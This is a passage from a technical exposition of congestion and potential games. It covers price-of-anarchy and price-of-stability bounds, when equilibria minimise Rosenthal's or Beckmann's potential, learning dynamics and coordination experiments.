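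The lowest possible social cost is 1/3, which occurs when each player contributes 1/3 and the pond stays below the target. The price of stability is therefore 3/2 and the price of anarchy is 3. The only symmetric equilibrium has the lowest social cost of any equilibrium, so someone who looked for the worst equilibrium only among symmetric profiles would find the best one.

We could replace the square terms with any other function of the other neighbour's choice. As long as both neighbours have the same function, the game stays symmetric and keeps its potential and its equilibria, but the social costs of those equilibria can change completely. Restricting contributions to multiples of a tenth makes the game finite, so it is isomorphic to a congestion game, though not necessarily to one with a common strategy set.

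Even subtracting a constant from resource costs can greatly change the price of anarchy. In the earlier square of resources, suppose the cost of each of a, b, c and d falls by 0.99. Every strategy includes exactly two of them, so every player's cost falls by 1.98 in every profile and incentives don't change. A resource now costs 0.01 for a single user and 1.01 for each of two users. The social costs of the two equilibria fall from 5 and 4 to 1.04 and 0.04. They still differ by 1, but the price of anarchy rises from 1.25 to 26.

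We can make the ratio as large as we like by subtracting amounts closer to 1. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that the price of anarchy is unbounded when costs have the form $ax + b$ and $b$ can be negative, even if every cost is positive at every load that can occur. They argue that such costs are realistic. For example, a machine that takes one second per task and one second to reset between tasks has cost $2x - 1$. The usual bounds on the price of anarchy assume that neither coefficient is negative.

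### The gap between the price of anarchy and the price of stability

Those bounds give an indirect proof that equilibria can differ in social cost. If a symmetric game's price of anarchy exceeds an upper bound on the price of stability, then its worst equilibrium has a higher social cost than its best.

The limit on the price of stability comes from the potential. Let every cost be $a_e x + b_e$ with non-negative coefficients. A resource with load $x$ then adds $a_e x^2 + b_e x$ to the social cost $C$ and $a_e x(x+1)/2 + b_e x$ to the potential. The second amount is at most the first and at least half of it, so $C/2 \le \Phi \le C$ for every profile. Let $s$ be a potential minimiser, which is an equilibrium, and let $s^*$ be a profile with the lowest social cost. Then

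$$C(s) \le 2\,\Phi(s) \le 2\,\Phi(s^*) \le 2\,C(s^*),$$

so the price of stability is at most 2. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, obtain a more general limit for players who put a weight $\alpha$ on the social cost and $1 - \alpha$ on their own. Their limit is $2/(1+\alpha)$, which is 2 for selfish players.

Kleer and Schäfer get a smaller upper bound, about 1.577, by also using the equilibrium condition. The profile $s$ has the lowest potential, and no player gains by switching from $s$ to their own strategy in $s^*$. Each of these facts gives an inequality, and adding the two with suitable weights bounds $C(s)$ in terms of $C(s^*)$ more tightly than either does alone.

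Bounds on the price of anarchy cannot use the potential in this way, because the worst equilibrium need not minimise it. They rely on the equilibrium condition alone. Let $x_e$ be the loads in any equilibrium $s$ and $y_e$ the loads in $s^*$. If player $i$ switched to their strategy in $s^*$, they would meet a load of at most $x_e + 1$ on each resource, and this would not lower their cost. Summing over the players gives

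$$C(s) \le \sum_e y_e\,\bigl(a_e(x_e+1) + b_e\bigr).$$

For all non-negative whole numbers $x$ and $y$, $y(x+1) \le \tfrac{5}{3}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}x^2$. The right-hand side is therefore at most $\tfrac{5}{3}C(s^*) + \tfrac{1}{3}C(s)$, as shown in Marco Scarsini's lecture slides. Subtracting $\tfrac{1}{3}C(s)$ from both sides and multiplying by $\tfrac{3}{2}$ gives $C(s) \le \tfrac{5}{2}C(s^*)$.

Symmetry makes more deviations available, since each player can also switch to anyone else's strategy in $s^*$. If we average over these $n$ deviations, the load a deviating player meets on a resource averages $(1 - 1/n)x_e + 1$, because some players were already on it. Repeating the calculation with this smaller load lowers the bound from $5/2$ to

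$$\frac{5n-2}{2n+1}.$$

George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias proved this bound for symmetric games with affine costs. For more than a decade, no one knew whether a road network with a single origin and destination could reach it. In *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* (2019), Correa, de Jong and colleagues constructed such a network for every number of players.

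Their two-player network has two main routes, each made up of three stretches that cost 2, 1 and 2 times their load, in that order. A free link leads from the end of each middle stretch to the start of the other. A player can drive straight along one route, or zigzag by taking the first stretch of one route, both middle stretches and the last stretch of the other route.

If the players drive straight along different routes, each has a cost of 5, for a total of 10. This is the optimum and also a strict equilibrium, because a player who switched to any other path would have a cost of at least 9. If they instead zigzag in opposite directions, they share both middle stretches, so each has a cost of 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8, for a total of 16. This is also an equilibrium. A player who switched to either straight route would still have a cost of 8, because the other player already uses two of its stretches,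 and switching to the other zigzag would raise the cost to 12. The price of anarchy is therefore 16/10 = 8/5, which matches the formula for $n = 2$. The potential is 14 at this equilibrium and 10 at the optimum.

With $n$ players the network has $n$ routes of $2n - 1$ stretches each. Correa and colleagues show that the zigzag equilibrium costs $n(5n-2)$ and the optimum costs $n(2n+1)$. For five players the ratio is 23/11, or about 2.09, which exceeds the upper bound of 2 on the price of stability. The ratio approaches 5/2 as the number of players grows. The optimum is also an equilibrium in each of these networks, so the price of stability is 1. This is because a free link always takes a player back a stretch, so every path has to cover all the stages of the journey, and a player who is alone on a straight route already does so at the lowest possible cost.

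For symmetric networks with linear costs, $a_e x$, Kleer and Schäfer lower the limit on the price of stability to 4/3, using a result by Dimitris Fotakis about potential minimisers. Let $f_e$ be the loads at a potential minimiser and $g_e$ the loads in any other profile. When everyone has the same origin and destination, the difference between the two profiles breaks up into cycles. Rerouting one player's worth of traffic around any of these cycles cannot lower the potential. Adding up the cycles gives

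$$\sum_{e:\, f_e > g_e} (f_e - g_e)\,c_e(f_e) \;\le\; \sum_{e:\, f_e < g_e} (g_e - f_e)\,c_e(f_e + 1).$$

With linear costs, this rearranges to a bound on the social cost of $f$. Each resource's term in the bound is at most $a_e(f_e^2/4 + g_e^2)$, so $C(f) \le \tfrac{1}{4}C(f) + C(g)$, which gives $C(f) \le \tfrac{4}{3}C(g)$. The argument does not apply to the zigzag equilibrium because some of the cycles involve both players. Neither player gains by rerouting alone, although they could lower the potential from 14 to 10 by rerouting together.

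The table below shows the highest value each price can take or approach in three classes of games when only pure equilibria count. *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (van den Bosse, Uetz and Walter, 2022) collects the values for the price of anarchy.

| Class of games | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| All congestion games with affine costs | 5/2 | about 1.577 |
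| Symmetric networks with linear costs and $n$ players | $(5n-2)/(2n+1)$ | at most 4/3 |
| Symmetric games with affine costs in which each strategy is one resource | 4/3 | 4/3 |

The two extremes in the last row can come from different games, so their being equal does not imply that all equilibria of one game have the same social cost. The game with costs of 1 and 2 on A and 2 and 3 on B belongs to this class, and its pure equilibria have social costs of 3 and 4. Every pure equilibrium in this class minimises the potential, so the pure equilibria of a game have equal potential even when their social costs differ. Chen and colleagues show that mixed equilibria can be worse still, with a price of anarchy arbitrarily close to 2.

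### Whether learning leads to the worst equilibria

In some of the best-known examples, the equilibria with high social cost don't matter, because players who learn from experience would never end up in them. Piliouras and colleagues examined where the worst equilibria lie on the potential in the games used to show that the price of anarchy can reach 5/2.

In one of these games, three players each choose between a good strategy with two resources and a bad one with three. All six resources cost their load. If everyone uses the bad strategy, each pays 5, and if everyone uses the good one, each pays 2, so the social costs are 15 and 6. The bad profile is an equilibrium because a player who switched alone would still pay 5. Let $q_i$ be the probability that player $i$ chooses the good strategy. From the cost differences that Piliouras and colleagues calculate, the expected potential is

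$$\overline{\Phi}(q) = 12 - 2\,(q_1q_2 + q_1q_3 + q_2q_3).$$

At the worst equilibrium, all three probabilities are zero and the potential is 12, its maximum. The potential stays at 12 if one player switches, but falls once two players give the good strategy positive probability. The worst equilibrium therefore maximises the potential, which is the opposite of what the premise about minimisers requires.

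This limits which equilibria players can reach by learning. Suppose that players gradually shift probability towards strategies that have had lower costs, and that the potential falls whenever they are not at an equilibrium. If they start by giving both strategies some probability, the potential starts below 12 and can never rise to it, so they cannot converge to the worst equilibrium, however close to it they start.

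The other main example is a network with four players, who have different origins and destinations. The social cost is 4 at the best equilibrium and 10 at the worst. The worst equilibrium is a saddle point of the potential. The potential there is 8, and it rises to 9 in some directions and falls in others to 4, its value at the best equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smooth learning processes, the set of starting points that lead to this worst equilibrium has zero volume.

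If a game reaches the bound exactly, the inequalities used to prove the bound must all hold with equality. Each player must then be indifferent between their equilibrium strategy and their strategy in the optimum, so the potential does not change when one player moves alone. Whether it rises or falls depends on what happens when several players move at once. Piliouras and colleagues expect the same pattern in other games that reach such bounds, but their proof covers only these standard constructions.

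Neither of their examples is a symmetric game, but the two-player network of Correa and colleagues behaves in the same way. We can compare a player's zigzag with a coin toss between the two straight routes:

| What the other player does | Cost of the zigzag | Expected cost of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzags the opposite way | 8 | 8 |
| Drives straight on either route | 9 | 7.5 |
| Takes the same zigzag | 12 | 8 |

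The zigzag is never better than choosing between the two straight routes with equal probability, and it is worse unless the other player is certain to zigzag the opposite way. This matters under the replicator dynamic, a standard model of learning in which the growth rate of a strategy's probability is proportional to how far its cost is below the player's average. Players who start by giving every path some probability cannot converge to the zigzag equilibrium. The ratio of the zigzag's probability to the geometric mean of the straight routes' probabilities always falls, but convergence would require it to grow without limit.

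But equilibria can still differ in social cost, even among those that learning can reach. A strict equilibrium is a local minimum of the potential, and players who start near it return to it. In the first game with A and B, where costs fall with use, B costs a player less whenever the other chooses A with probability below 1/3. If both players start below 1/3, both move towards B and stay there, at a social cost of 2 instead of 0.

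In the square of resources, the cost of an equilibrium can trade off against its stability. Let the toll on each row be $k$ instead of 1/2, with $k$ between 0 and 1. The two rows then have a social cost of $4 + 2k$, compared with 4 for the two columns. Suppose that one player considers only the top row and the left column, and the other only the bottom row and the right column. If one player takes their column with probability $v$, the other player's row costs $2 + k + v$ and their column costs $3 - v$, so the row costs less when $v < (1-k)/2$.

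With a toll of 1/2, players who both start with less than a 1/4 chance of taking a column settle on the rows and pay 25% more than necessary. With a toll of 0.9, the excess rises to 45%, but the 1/4 threshold falls to 1/20. With a toll of 1, the excess reaches 50%, but the players no longer settle on the rows from any starting point with positive probabilities on both columns.

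## When every equilibrium minimises the potential

In the square of resources, two players on the rows would both gain by moving to the columns together, but neither gains by moving alone. Players can't get stuck this way when they can adjust their strategies by arbitrarily small amounts and the potential is smooth and convex. Every equilibrium then minimises the potential.

### Adding up the players' conditions

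Suppose each player chooses a strategy from a convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. The strategy set is convex for a firm that can divide its load among several roads, but not for a driver who must pick one. Suppose also that the potential $\Phi$ is convex and continuously differentiable, and write $\nabla_i \Phi$ for its derivatives with respect to player $i$'s strategy.

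Let $x^*$ be a Nash equilibrium and $x$ any other profile. Player $i$ could move a small fraction $t$ of the way from $x_i^*$ to $x_i$. This can't lower the player's cost, so it can't lower $\Phi$ either. Dividing the change in $\Phi$ by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero gives

$$\nabla_i \Phi(x^*) \cdot (x_i - x_i^*) \ge 0.$$

There is one such inequality for each player, and adding them up gives

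$$\sum_i \nabla_i \Phi(x^*) \cdot (x_i - x_i^*) \ge 0.$$

Because $\Phi$ is differentiable, the left-hand side is its slope at $x^*$ when all the players move towards $x$ at once. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so

$$\Phi(x) \ge \Phi(x^*) + \sum_i \nabla_i \Phi(x^*) \cdot (x_i - x_i^*) \ge \Phi(x^*).$$

Since $x$ could be any profile, $x^*$ minimises the potential.

These conditions hold for the two firms that each split one unit of load between a congestible road and a constant-cost road. Their potential, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_1x_2 - x_1 - x_2$, is strictly convex, so it has only one minimiser. Setting its derivatives to zero gives $2x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 + 2x_2 = 1$. In the only equilibrium, therefore, each firm sends a third of its load down the congestible road.

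The neighbours who pump water into a shared pond also meet the conditions, but every point on the line $x + y = 1$ minimises their potential, and these points have different social costs. Convexity therefore doesn't determine the equilibrium social cost unless the minimiser is unique or all minimisers have the same social cost.

The same argument rarely works for the mixed strategies of a finite game. The probabilities form a convex set and the expected potential is smooth, but it is hardly ever convex. If two players choose A with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected potential is $\alpha + \beta p + \gamma q + \delta pq$. Unless $\delta$ is zero, the last term curves upwards in one diagonal direction and downwards in the other. If $\delta$ is zero, neither player's best choice depends on what the other does. Because the expected potential isn't convex, the 200 travellers can be in equilibrium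 when they all toss coins, although that doesn't minimise it.

### Correlated equilibrium and Neyman's theorem

The result also covers players who randomise, and even players who coordinate their randomising. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing, and a traffic light shows green to one of them and red to the other at random. Each driver sees only their own signal, but neither gains by disobeying it. In general, a correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $\mu$ over profiles from which a mediator could draw a profile $x$ and tell each player only their own part, $x_i$, without giving anyone a reason to disobey. Formally, for every player $i$ and every rule $\xi_i$ that replaces each recommended strategy with another,

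$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\text{cost}_i(x)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\text{cost}_i(\xi_i(x_i), x_{-i})].$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' draws are independent. The larger set could in principle contain worse outcomes.

Neyman (1997) proved in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* that if the strategy sets are convex, the costs are bounded and the potential is smooth and convex, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of potential minimisers. If the strategy sets are also compact (closed and bounded, in this setting) and the potential is strictly convex, the only correlated equilibrium puts probability one on the unique minimiser.

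Ui (2008), in *Correlated equilibrium and concave games*, gives a proof for the case where a minimiser $x^*$ exists. At any profile $x$, convexity gives

$$\sum_i \nabla_i \Phi(x) \cdot (x_i^* - x_i) \le \Phi(x^*) - \Phi(x),$$

and the right-hand side is negative unless $x$ is itself a minimiser. Now suppose $\mu$ gives positive probability to profiles that are not minimisers. The left-hand side is then negative on average, so at least one player's own term is negative on average. That player can adopt the rule of always moving a small fraction of the way from the recommended strategy towards $x_i^*$. The rule requires no knowledge of what the others have been told, and it lowers the player's expected cost, so $\mu$ is not a correlated equilibrium.

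The converse also holds, and the lecture slides *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) state the theorem in both directions. If every profile in a mixture minimises the potential, each is a Nash equilibrium, so no player would gain by disobeying even if they knew which profile the mediator had drawn. The neighbours at the pond could therefore toss a single coin to decide who does all the pumping. They could not randomise independently in equilibrium, because some pairs of draws would not satisfy $x + y = 1$.

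Ui also shows that uniqueness doesn't require a potential. It is enough that, for any two different profiles $x$ and $y$,

$$\sum_i \bigl(\nabla_i\, \text{cost}_i(x) - \nabla_i\, \text{cost}_i(y)\bigr) \cdot (x_i - y_i) > 0,$$

provided that costs are smooth and strategy sets are compact and convex. In a game with an exact potential, this condition is equivalent to strict convexity of the potential. But it also holds in the version of the two-firm game where the congestible road costs the square of its load, which has no exact potential. Each firm there sends about 35% of its load down that road, and there is no other equilibrium, correlated or not.

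### A kink in the potential

Convexity is not enough if the potential has a kink. Suppose two players each choose an effort between 0 and 1, and each bears half their own effort minus twice the lower of the two efforts:

$$\text{cost}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}x_i - 2\min(x_1, x_2), \qquad \Phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\min(x_1, x_2).$$

The potential is convex, but it has a kink wherever the efforts are equal. If both players choose effort $t$, a player who raises their effort by $d$ increases their own cost by $d/2$ and gains nothing. A player who lowers their effort by $d$ saves $d/2$ but loses $2d$. Every profile with equal efforts is therefore a strict equilibrium. The potential there is $-t$, so only full effort minimises it. The social cost is $-3t$, which is 0 in the worst equilibrium and $-3$ in the best.

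The proof fails where it adds up the players' slopes. If either player alone raises their effort, the potential rises at a rate of 1/2. If both raise their efforts at once, it falls at a rate of 1, because the lower of the two efforts rises only when both players move. If the potential were differentiable, it would rise at a rate of 1, the sum of the two slopes.

Smoothing the kink would restore the result. Suppose we replace the minimum in the formula with a smooth, concave function that treats both players alike and equals $t$ when both efforts are $t$. If one player then works harder, starting from equal efforts, the function rises half as fast as that player's effort. Each extra unit of effort saves the player 1 and costs 1/2 at the margin, so equal efforts below 1 are no longer an equilibrium. If the smoothing is very slight, however, a player can gain only very little by working harder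 alone.

If effort comes in steps, this is a symmetric congestion game in which each step is a resource. With steps of 0.1, for example, a player who chooses effort 0.3 uses the first three steps. The cost of each step falls with use, from 0.05 for a lone user to $-0.15$ for each of two users.

### What people do in the minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran experiments with a larger version of this game. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes them in detail. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University repeatedly chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. In the main treatment, with groups of 14 to 16, a subject's payoff in each round was

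$$\$0.60 + \$0.20 \times (\text{lowest effort in the group}) - \$0.10 \times (\text{own effort}).$$

After each round, the subjects usually learned only the lowest effort anyone had chosen. If everyone chose 7, each earned \$1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned \$0.70. Every outcome in which all subjects choose the same effort is a strict equilibrium, so refinements that require an equilibrium to survive small mistakes do not rule out any of these outcomes.

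With costs as negative payoffs and $n$ players at a common effort $e$, the potential is $(0.10n - 0.20)e$ dollars plus a constant. For a group of 15 that is $1.30e$, which is lowest at effort 1. Suppose the players raise their effort by one unit in turn. The first 14 each lose 10 cents, because the lowest effort has not changed yet. The last player's move raises the lowest effort, which pays everyone 20 cents, so that player gains 10 cents after paying for the extra effort. The potential adds up only the changes that players' own moves make to their own payoffs, so it records a loss of \$1.30, although each of the 15 ends up 10 cents better off. Because it leaves out the 20 cents that the last move gives each of the other 14, its minimiser is the worst of the seven pure equilibria for the group.

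The other treatments changed the cost of effort or the size of the group.

| Treatment | Cost per unit of effort | Potential minimiser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | \$0.10 | Effort 1 | 72% reached effort 1 within 10 rounds |
| Large group, free effort | \$0 | Effort 7 | 96% reached effort 7 by round 5 |
| Large group, costly effort again | \$0.10 | Effort 1 | 84% reached effort 1 within 5 rounds |
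| Fixed pairs | \$0.10 | Any common effort | 90% reached effort 7 within 7 rounds |
| Pairs that changed every round | \$0.10 | Any common effort | No clear trend |

Monderer and Shapley proposed the potential minimiser as a rule for selecting an equilibrium, and noted that it agrees with these results, though perhaps by coincidence. The rule fits the results well in the large groups. In pairs, all the common efforts have the same potential, so the rule makes no prediction. The obvious alternative, choosing the equilibrium that is best for everyone, predicts effort 7 throughout and fails badly in the large groups with costly effort.

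The rule might work because the potential selects the best response to a belief that every number of other participants is equally likely. Yildiz notes this for games with two actions where joining becomes more attractive as more people join. A subject in a group of 15 with this belief would see a 1 in 15 chance that all the others raise their effort. Raising one's own effort would then cost 10 cents and bring an expected gain of 1.3 cents.

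Crawford prefers to explain the results through learning. In a large group, a single cautious player is enough to make high effort a bad choice, and the others then adapt. In a fixed pair, a subject can also hope to influence what the partner does later. This explanation also covers experiments in which the same researchers based payoffs on the median effort of groups of nine. The main version of that game fails the four-step test. In one cycle, the movers' payoffs change by $-20$, $+10$, $-5$ and $+5$ cents, which sum to $-10$ rather than zero, so there is no exact potential to minimise. With a few minor exceptions, the groups converged on their first-round median effort.

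### Indivisible choices

As with the jobs at the two computing centres, a convex formula doesn't guarantee the result when choices are indivisible. Ui (2006), in *Discrete Concavity for Potential Games*, gives a small example with two players who have the same payoff, which is therefore also a potential:

$$v(x_1, x_2) = -x_1^2 - x_2^2 + x_1x_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2.$$

This function is strictly concave, which is the payoff equivalent of a strictly convex potential for costs. If each player can choose any number from 0 to 1, the equilibrium conditions are $2x_1 = x_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}$ and $2x_2 = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}$. The only solution is $(7/18, 4/9)$, where the payoff is highest.

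If each player must choose either 0 or 1, the payoffs are:

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses 0** | 0 | −1/2 |
| **Player 1 chooses 1** | −2/3 | −1/6 |

Both $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ are now equilibria, but only $(0, 0)$ is optimal. At $(1, 1)$, player 1 would like to reduce $x_1$ to 2/3, but the only smaller choice is 0, which is so far below 2/3 that it is worse than staying at 1.

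Ui looks for a condition on the discrete potential that rules out such equilibria. Each player's strategies are numbered with consecutive integers, and a step changes one player's number by one. In terms of costs, the *larger midpoint property* requires that, for every two profiles two steps apart, at least one profile midway between them has a potential below the higher of their two potentials. If the two potentials are equal, a midpoint's potential must be no higher than theirs.

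When this property holds, a profile is a pure equilibrium exactly when it minimises the potential. The proof follows a shortest route from an equilibrium to any other profile, always taking the available step that leads to the lowest potential. The first step cannot lower the potential, because the starting profile is an equilibrium. If a later step were the first to lower it, the profile just before that step would have a higher potential than the one after it and at least as high a potential as the one before it. The other midpoints between those two profiles would have no lower potential, since each step leads to the lowest available. That would violate the property, so the potential never falls along the route.

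Other definitions of discrete convexity are not enough, because they guarantee a global minimum only when improving joint moves by several players are also ruled out. An equilibrium rules out only profitable moves by one player at a time. Ui's example satisfies one of these definitions, due to the operations researcher Bruce Miller, and still has the bad equilibrium. It fails the midpoint property because the two midpoints between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have lower payoffs than either endpoint. Ui left open whether the midpoint property also makes every correlated equilibrium a mixture of optimal profiles, as in Neyman's theorem for the smooth case.

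The midpoint property is sufficient but not necessary for every pure equilibrium to minimise the potential. Suppose two drivers choose between two roads, and the cost of each road is the number of drivers on it. The drivers take different roads in every pure equilibrium, and the potential is 2, its minimum. If they switch from one equilibrium to the other in two steps, they share a road after the first step, and the potential there is 3. The midpoint property therefore fails, even though every pure equilibrium minimises the potential. Congestion games of this kind need a different argument to show that their equilibria minimise the potential.

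### When each player chooses one resource

If all $n$ players choose exactly one resource each from the same set, and costs never fall as load rises, then every pure equilibrium minimises Rosenthal's potential. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves this by moving players one at a time from a potential minimiser to another supposed equilibrium. A shorter proof exchanges tickets instead of players.

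Suppose each resource $e$ has tickets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and ticket $k$ has the value $c_e(k)$. If $n_e$ players use the resource, they hold its first $n_e$ tickets. Each of these players has the same actual cost, $c_e(n_e)$, which is the value of the last ticket in use, whichever ticket they hold. Rosenthal's potential is the sum of the values of all $n$ tickets in use across the resources.

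At an equilibrium, no user of a resource $e$ would gain by switching to another resource $f$, so

$$c_e(n_e) \le c_f(n_f + 1).$$

The left-hand side is the price of the most expensive ticket in use on $e$, and the right-hand side is the price of the cheapest unused ticket on $f$. Within a resource, later tickets never cost less than earlier ones, so every ticket in use costs at most as much as every unused ticket. Any other profile exchanges some of the tickets in use for the same number of unused ones, which cannot lower the total price. The equilibrium therefore minimises the potential.

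The argument also shows that two pure equilibria can have different loads only if, at each of them, some player could switch resources without changing their own cost. If every switch at one equilibrium would raise the player's cost, all pure equilibria have the same loads and therefore the same social cost.

For example, suppose six drivers choose among three roads. Each driver's cost is the load on road A, 2.5 times the load on road B, or a constant 3.5 on road C. The six cheapest tickets cost 1, 2 and 3 on A, 2.5 on B, and 3.5 each for two on C. Every pure equilibrium therefore has three drivers on A, one on B and two on C, with a potential of 15.5 and a social cost of 18.5. The next ticket on C also costs 3.5, but swapping it for another ticket on C doesn't change the number of drivers on any road.

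In this class of games, all pure equilibria have the same social cost when no two resources tie. With a tie, their social costs can differ, as in the earlier game with costs of 1 and 2 on A and 2 and 3 on B, whose equilibria have social costs of 4 and 3. Mixed equilibria can have a different social cost even without a tie, as when the 200 travellers toss coins.

An equilibrium is also easy to find in these games. Players can arrive one at a time and choose the resource with the lowest cost to them at that moment, which assigns the tickets in increasing order of cost. No one can later lower their cost by switching. Bilò and colleagues point out that this takes a number of operations proportional to $nm$, where $m$ is the number of resources.

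Each assumption matters. If players have access to different resources, an exchange may require someone to take a ticket that they cannot use. In an example by Bilò and colleagues, Ann can use road 2 or 3 and Bob can use road 1 or 3. The cost of using road 1 or 3 equals its load, and the cost of using road 2 is twice its load. If Ann takes road 2 and Bob takes road 3, neither can gain by switching, and the potential is 3. Ann taking road 3 and Bob taking road 1 is also an equilibrium, but its potential is 2. To lower the potential from 3 to 2 by an exchange, Ann would have to swap her ticket on road 2, which costs 2, for the ticket on road 1, which costs 1, but only Bob can use road 1.

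The result also fails if each player chooses two resources. Suppose two players each choose any two of four resources, whose costs are 1, 4, 2 and 2 times their loads. If one player takes resources 1 and 2 and the other takes 3 and 4, they are in an equilibrium with potential 9 and social cost 9. If both take resource 1 and each takes a different one of the last two, they are in an equilibrium with potential 7 and social cost 8. The loads in the second equilibrium differ from those in the first only by moving one unit from resource 2, where it costs 4, to resource 1, where it costs 2. The player on resource 2 can't make this move because they already use resource 1 and can't use it twice. The other player could switch to resource 1 but would save nothing, because each of their current resources also costs 2.

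### Finding a minimiser in a network

In a road network where all players have the same origin and destination, an algorithm can find a potential minimiser quickly, even if other equilibria exist. In *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) do this by solving a minimum-cost flow problem, the standard problem of sending goods through a network at the lowest total cost. They replace each edge $e$ with $n$ parallel copies that can each carry one unit, at costs of $c_e(1), c_e(2), \dots, c_e(n)$. If costs never fall with load, the cheapest way to send $k$ units along the edge is to use its first $k$ copies, and their total cost equals the edge's contribution to Rosenthal's potential.

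A minimum-cost flow of $n$ whole units from the origin to the destination therefore minimises the potential, and dividing this flow into $n$ paths gives each player a route. Fast algorithms find such a flow in whole units, so no player has to split between routes.

Fabrikant and colleagues illustrate their model with three players travelling from S to T, either through X, through Y, or through X and then Y. The costs for one, two and three users are:

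| Edge | One user | Two users | Three users |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |

If one player takes each route, their costs are 5 through X, 9 through Y and 9 through both. The potential is 18, and the player going through Y would save 1 by switching to the route through X. The minimum-cost flow sends two players through X and one through Y. It uses two copies of each edge through X, costing 2 and 3, and one copy of each edge through Y, costing 4 and 1, so the potential is 15. The players' costs are 6, 6 and 5. Every pure equilibrium in this network has these loads.

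But the algorithm also finds a potential minimiser in networks that have other equilibria. In the two-player zigzag network of Correa and colleagues, it would send the players down different straight routes, but the zigzag, which has a higher social cost, would still be an equilibrium. Finding the minimiser therefore gives an upper bound on the social cost of the best equilibrium but not of the worst.

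In other symmetric games, how hard it is to find a minimiser depends on how many resources a player can use at once. For costs that never fall as load increases, the table shows how hard it is to find a minimiser and how hard it is to find a pure equilibrium.

| Symmetric game | Do all pure equilibria minimise the potential? | Finding a minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| One resource per strategy | Yes | Fast, by choosing in turn |
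| Up to two resources per strategy | Not always | Fast, by a matching algorithm |
| Up to three or more resources per strategy | Not always | NP-hard in general |
| Paths in a network | Not always | Fast, by minimum-cost flow |

Bilò and colleagues prove the hardness result by reduction from a well-known NP-complete problem. Given a set of $3q$ objects and a list of permitted triples, the problem is to decide whether $q$ of the triples cover every object exactly once. In their game, each of $q$ players chooses a permitted triple, and each object's cost equals the number of players using it. The potential can be as low as $3q$ only if no two players share an object, so finding its minimum would solve the problem.

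Fabrikant and colleagues show that finding even one pure equilibrium of a general symmetric congestion game is as hard as any problem in PLS, the class of searches for a solution that no small change can improve. Their proof turns a game without symmetry into a symmetric one. For each original player, it adds a new resource to all of that player's strategies, with zero cost for one user but an extremely high cost for two. It then lets every player use all the strategies. In equilibrium, exactly one player takes each original player's role.

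We could also try to rule out bad equilibria by considering only equilibria that survive small mistakes. In a perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy remains a best response along some sequence of ever smaller mistakes by the others. The two-player zigzag equilibrium fails this test for the same reason learning players avoid it. The rows in the square of resources pass because they form a strict equilibrium. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* shows that a fast algorithm can find a pure perfect equilibrium in any symmetric network game, but also that known lower bounds on the price of anarchy in congestion games with polynomial costs extend to perfect equilibria.

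## Many small users: the case where the claim holds

In the square of resources, two players can get stuck on the rows because a player who moves to a column brings a whole unit of load. If the two units of traffic instead consist of countless tiny drivers, a driver who leaves the top row for the left column meets a load of 1 on both resources in that column, so the driver's cost is 2 instead of 2.5. The rows are therefore no longer an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, half the traffic takes each column, and the social cost is 4.

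In every nonatomic congestion game whose costs never fall as load rises, all equilibria minimise a potential and have the same social cost.

### The Beckmann potential

The users belong to one or more populations, and a symmetric game has just one. Population $k$ has mass $r_k$ and its own set of routes. A flow puts load $x_e$ on resource $e$, whose cost function $c_e$ is continuous and non-decreasing. As before, a flow is an equilibrium when every route in use has the lowest cost available to its users.

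In their 1956 book *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten characterised these equilibria as the solutions of a minimisation problem. The function to minimise is

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_e \int_0^{x_e} c_e(u)\,du.$$

This is Rosenthal's potential with an integral in place of the sum over whole users. If a small amount $\delta$ of traffic switches from route $P$ to route $Q$, each switching user's cost changes by about the cost of $Q$ minus the cost of $P$, and $\Phi$ changes by about $\delta$ times that difference. If the 200 travellers are treated as a continuous quantity, the potential at an even split is 5,000, compared with 5,010 for whole cars.

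The slope of each integral is $c_e(x_e)$. Since this never falls as $x_e$ rises, each integral is a convex function of its load. Loads are sums of route flows, so $\Phi$ is a convex function of the flow.

Every minimiser is an equilibrium, because if a route in use cost more than an alternative, moving a little traffic to the alternative would lower $\Phi$. For the converse, let $x$ be the loads in an equilibrium and $y$ the loads in any other flow. If resource costs stayed at their equilibrium levels, no rearrangement of the users could lower their total cost, because everyone is already on a cheapest route. Hence

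$$\sum_e c_e(x_e)(y_e - x_e) \ge 0.$$

The left-hand side is the slope of $\Phi$ at $x$ toward $y$, so convexity gives $\Phi(y) \ge \Phi(x)$, as in the proof for finitely many players. *Potential in Population Games* (Milchtaich, 2024) proves the same equivalence for a much wider class of games with large populations.

### Why all equilibria have the same social cost

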